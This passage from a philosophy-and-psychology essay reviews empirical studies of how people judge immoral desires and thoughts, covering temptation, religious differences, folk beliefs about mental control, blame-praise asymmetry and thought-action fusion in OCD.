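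*Temptation and Virtue* applies this explanation to Starmans and Bloom's results. Wanting to play outside is innocent, and becomes a temptation only because the child has promised to tidy up. The paper's later experiments tested this explanation against two others. Whether the characters were children or adults made no difference. It made some difference whether the untempted character disliked the alternative anyway, as when a child tidies up because she hates playing outside, but the preference reversed only when the temptation was itself immoral.

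This is close to Maimonides's solution, in which resisting a desire is better than not having it only if the desire is innocent. The agreement suggests that people who seem to disagree about temptation are often thinking of different temptations, though it doesn't prove Maimonides right.

People's preference for the untempted is also small compared with the weight they give to actions. In the first experiment in *Temptation and Virtue*, 141 American adults read 16 stories, including one about a woman deciding whether to smoke at an asthmatic boy's birthday party, and rated each character's morality from 1 to 7. Among characters who felt torn, those who did wrong scored about 2.9 points lower than those who did right. Among characters who did right, those who felt torn scored only about 0.13 points lower than those who didn't, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical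 significance. Participants were also divided about the characters who did right, with 69 rating the untorn ones higher, 41 rating the torn ones higher, and 31 rating them equally.

The stories in these experiments are mild, and nobody in them wants to kill anyone. Starmans (2017) herself thinks that resisting some temptations is unlikely to earn a person credit. Doyle's sister would probably win more easily than these figures suggest.

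### Religion and immoral thoughts

The character in the gym story has a conflicting desire and does something about it. Adam Cohen and Paul Rozin wanted to know what people think of someone who has an immoral thought and does nothing about it. The idea came from Jimmy Carter, a Protestant, who admitted to *Playboy* while running for president that he had lusted after women in his heart.

For their 2001 paper, "Religion and the Morality of Mentality", Cohen and Rozin gave Jewish and Protestant students in the United States stories about people who had thoughts or feelings they did not act on. One character disliked his parents, another thought about having an affair, and a third thought about harming a professor's dog in revenge. The four studies had between 98 and 196 participants. Both groups condemned immoral behaviour, but the Protestants judged the thoughts more harshly.

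The Protestants were also more likely to believe that people can control their thoughts and that thoughts lead to actions. When Cohen and Rozin adjusted for these beliefs, the gap between the groups shrank somewhat. It almost disappeared when they adjusted for how far each person agreed that thoughts matter morally as much as actions. In *Religion, Likelihood of Action, and the Morality of Mentality*, Cohen (2003) later found that the belief that thoughts lead to actions did not fully explain the difference. So many of the Protestants, like Adams, seem to have objected to the thought itself, not just to what the man might do.

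Wormley, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality of Mentality and Culture*, repeated the last of the four studies with 833 people in five countries. Reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data, which made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards for its interesting result. All participants read about Mr B, a recently married man who sometimes "consciously entertains thoughts" about having an affair with an attractive colleague, who would be willing.

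Participants then gave their impressions of Mr B and said how strongly they agreed that immoral thoughts are as bad as immoral actions. In the table, an impression below zero is worse than the average across all groups.

| Group | People | Impression of Mr B | "As bad as" (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Jews | 94 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Israeli Jews | 106 | 0.26 | 2.63 |
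| American Protestants | 91 | −0.16 | 3.16 |
| Brazilian Protestants | 160 | −0.33 | 4.07 |
| American Catholics | 87 | −0.09 | 2.62 |
| Irish Catholics | 89 | 0.28 | 2.55 |
| Non-religious Americans | 68 | 0.26 | 1.90 |
| Non-religious Chinese | 138 | −0.18 | 2.75 |

American Jews and Protestants differed in their impressions by 0.66 standard deviations, close to the 0.71 in the original study. Differences in how strongly people equated immoral thoughts with immoral actions again accounted for nearly all of the gap. This tendency also varied by country, and was stronger among Israeli Jews than American Jews and among Brazilian Protestants than American Protestants.

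Some of these comparisons are fragile. When Wormley and colleagues compared only American Jews and Protestants, the difference between them remained after controlling for sex, education and religiosity. When they compared all four American groups with the same controls, only the difference between Jews and Catholics remained. They also found that the questions did not work in quite the same way in every group, so the averages may not be strictly comparable. And the only story was about sex, which some cultures treat more strictly than others.

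The study also can't show how much worse people think acting on the desire is, because nobody read a version in which Mr B has the affair. On average, American Protestants were close to neutral about whether thoughts are as bad as actions, and only the Brazilians clearly agreed that they are. Weiss, Forstmann and Burgmer (2021) mention other research in which people condemned fictitious harm less than the same harm actually done.

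Mr B chooses to keep thinking about the affair, though nothing in the story shows whether he wants to have it. He is like Doyle in the weeks when Doyle enjoys picturing Pike dead, not on the night when the wish frightens him and passes. A Protestant who disapproves of Mr B might judge quite differently a man who was dismayed to find himself attracted to a colleague and went back to work.

### How much control people think others have

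Philosophers on both sides of the debate about blame usually accept that people cannot drop a desire at will, but the public seems less sure. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin report four studies in which ordinary people judged that others had at least moderate intentional control over many mental states. How much control they attributed seemed to vary between emotions, desires and beliefs.

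In their 2019 paper *Lay beliefs about the controllability of everyday mental states*, Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin examined how people's judgements of someone's control over a mental state relate to their judgements of his responsibility and character. They found evidence that judgements of control affect the other judgements. People who thought someone could control an objectionable attitude held him more responsible for it and were more willing to confront him about it.

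The participants who read about the asthmatic boy's party made similar assumptions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the characters' control over their thoughts at 5.7 on average and over their actions at 6.1. The difference is surprisingly small, since Doyle would find it hard to stop wanting Pike dead but could easily leave the shotgun alone.

In a later study, described in PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs*, Cusimano and Goodwin found that people think others have more voluntary control over their beliefs than they themselves have over their own. When judging other people, participants were more likely to rely on general principles, such as that anyone can choose to believe anything. Cusimano thinks the sense of having little control is probably closer to the truth, though he says psychologists have not settled the matter. The study was about beliefs,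 but people probably sometimes make the same mistake about desires. Doyle may know that he can't switch off his wish, while his neighbours assume that he could if he tried.

### Desires behind an act

People also take desires into account when they judge what someone has done. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise* (Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey, 2003) compared deliberate acts with impulsive ones. In one story, Jack smashes the window of a car that has parked too close to his. In another, he gives a homeless man his only jacket in freezing weather. In some versions he acts calmly and deliberately, and in others overwhelming anger or sympathy makes him do it.

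In the first experiment, 189 Yale students each read three stories of this kind. They blamed people less for bad acts done on impulse than for deliberate ones, but praised impulsive good acts about as much as deliberate ones. If a lack of control were all that mattered, it should have reduced praise too.

Pizarro and colleagues explain the difference by *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. Harry Frankfurt popularized the idea with the example of an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that people assume a man overcome by rage would rather not feel it, while a man overcome by sympathy is glad to feel it. People then judge each man by the desire they think he accepts.

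The second experiment tested this explanation with 47 students. They praised the man less for a generous impulse, and blamed him less for a destructive one, when the story said that he would rather not have had it. In the third experiment, 37 students estimated how much each person wanted to have his impulse. Controlling for these estimates removed the difference between praise and blame.

The third result is weaker than it sounds. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral, the students rated the impulsive wrongdoers at 4.8. They thought the wrongdoers were nearly neutral about their impulses, though less welcoming of them than the people who did good. The samples in the last two experiments were also small, and all the participants were Yale students.

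More recent work suggests that people may rely on their own values rather than look for second-order desires. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe argued in "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014) that people tend to think everyone is good deep down. Their participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered good, and what they considered good depended on their own values. It made no difference whether the behaviour came from the person's beliefs or from his feelings. On this account, Doyle's neighbours might say that the wish to kill isn't the real Doyle because they disapprove of killing, whatever Doyle himself thinks of the wish. They might say the same of a wholeheartedly vengeful man, even though he has no second-order desire that could excuse him.

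A bad desire can also make a harmless act look worse. *Benefiting From Misfortune* (Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman, 2012) describes four studies about people who profit from a misfortune they neither cause nor intend, for instance by betting that a company's shares will fall or that a natural disaster will occur. Participants still blamed the people who profited, apparently because they suspected them of wanting the misfortune to happen.

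Since betting on an earthquake doesn't make one more likely, this suggests that many people judge a desire by its object, as Hurka does. But profiting from something is poor evidence of wanting it. Undertakers earn their living from other people's deaths and don't usually want more people to die. Placing a bet is also an action, so the studies don't show what people would think of a man who merely hoped for an earthquake. Pizarro and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, because every character in them acts on his impulse.

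### Thought-action fusion

Some people judge their own thoughts far more severely than anyone else would. Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) involves recurring unwanted thoughts, and rituals such as washing or checking that people feel driven to perform. In 1996 Roz Shafran, Dana Thordarson and Stanley Rachman published a questionnaire about *thought-action fusion*, a habit of mind that they thought contributed to OCD. In its moral form, a person believes that having a bad thought is morally much like doing the bad thing. In its likelihood form, a person believes that thinking about an event makes it more likely to happen.

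The questionnaire has 19 statements, which people rate from 0 (disagree strongly) to 4 (agree strongly):

| Part | Statements | What a person who scores highly believes |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 12 | Thinking of a cruel remark to a friend is almost as unacceptable as making it |
| Likelihood, for others | 4 | Picturing a relative in a car crash makes the crash more likely |
| Likelihood, for oneself | 3 | Picturing one's own accident makes it more likely |

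Shafran and colleagues found higher scores among people with obsessions than among people without them. The usual explanation is a vicious circle. Suppose a new father has a sudden image of dropping his baby down the stairs. Most parents would shudder and forget it. But if he thinks the image makes him nearly as bad as a murderer, he may be horrified, watch himself for further signs and refuse to carry the baby. These reactions keep the image on his mind.

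Psychologists are still working out how this circle operates. Shemrani, Najafi and Khosravani (2025), in *Thought-Action Fusion Associated with Obsessive–Compulsive Symptomatology in OCD Patients*, examined whether depression, suppressing thoughts and avoiding unpleasant experiences help explain the link between thought-action fusion and symptoms. *The association between OCD and shame* (2022), a meta-analysis, found that people who feel more shame tend to have more severe symptoms. It did not measure thought-action fusion, but one would expect shame in a person who considers himself wicked for his thoughts. Such correlations can't show which comes first, since years of horrible thoughts might also convince someone that he is a horrible person.

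In 2010 Jedidiah Siev, Dianne Chambless and Jonathan Huppert reported that Christians scored higher than Jews on the moral part of the questionnaire, whether or not they had symptoms. Higher moral scores went with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms among the Jews but not among the Christians. The belief may be a sign of trouble mainly in someone whose community does not teach it, so it is hard to treat it as a symptom in itself.

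The link with OCD is not a strong reason to stop condemning desires altogether, though it is sometimes taken as one. The father with the terrible image does not want to drop his baby, so he can be wrong to condemn himself even if some desires are vicious. Most philosophers who criticise desires also do not go as far as believing that a thought is about as bad as the deed. Adams need not think silent anger is as bad as an assault, and Hurka considers a malicious wish less bad than the harm itself. Even Abelard equates thought and deed only in a person who is ready to act.

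Still, OCD gives people a good reason to be careful about how they criticize desires. A preacher who tells a congregation that wanting to kill is a sin may be right, but the sermon is most likely to keep awake a listener with OCD who fears wanting to kill someone but never has.

### Common opinion as evidence

The number of people who disapprove of a desire does not settle whether it is wrong. If it did, Doyle's wish could become wrong only because he flew from New York to São Paulo. American Jews and Brazilian Protestants disagree about whether immoral thoughts are as bad as immoral actions, so one group must be mistaken, unless they understand the question differently.

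To measure impressions of Mr B, Wormley and colleagues combined answers to five questions, including how his thoughts affected people's view of his character and how sinful those thoughts were. Someone could think less of Mr B without believing that he had broken any duty, so we can't tell from the combined score whether the groups disagree about vice, wrongness or both. Asking about each separately would make the results much more useful to philosophers.

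Surveys matter more directly to arguments that rely on what people ordinarily think. Adams's example of the ungrateful man, for instance, depends on readers blaming him without asking about his earlier choices. But if most people assume that others can control their attitudes, readers may blame the man because they assume he could have been grateful. Their reaction would then be no evidence against volitionists such as Levy.

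Adams could reply that he tells his readers the ingratitude was involuntary, and that many of them still blame the man. That is a fair reply if they believe him. A study could test this by giving people the story, checking that they accept that the man could not have felt otherwise, and measuring how much they still blame him. Cusimano and Goodwin's results suggest that they would blame him less. If they still blamed him a good deal, Adams would have better support from common opinion than he has now, though Levy could still say that common opinion was wrong.

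The same results are a problem for people who blame Doyle because they think he could stop wanting Pike dead if he chose to. These people already believe that blame requires control, so if they overestimate his control, they should blame him less by their own standard.
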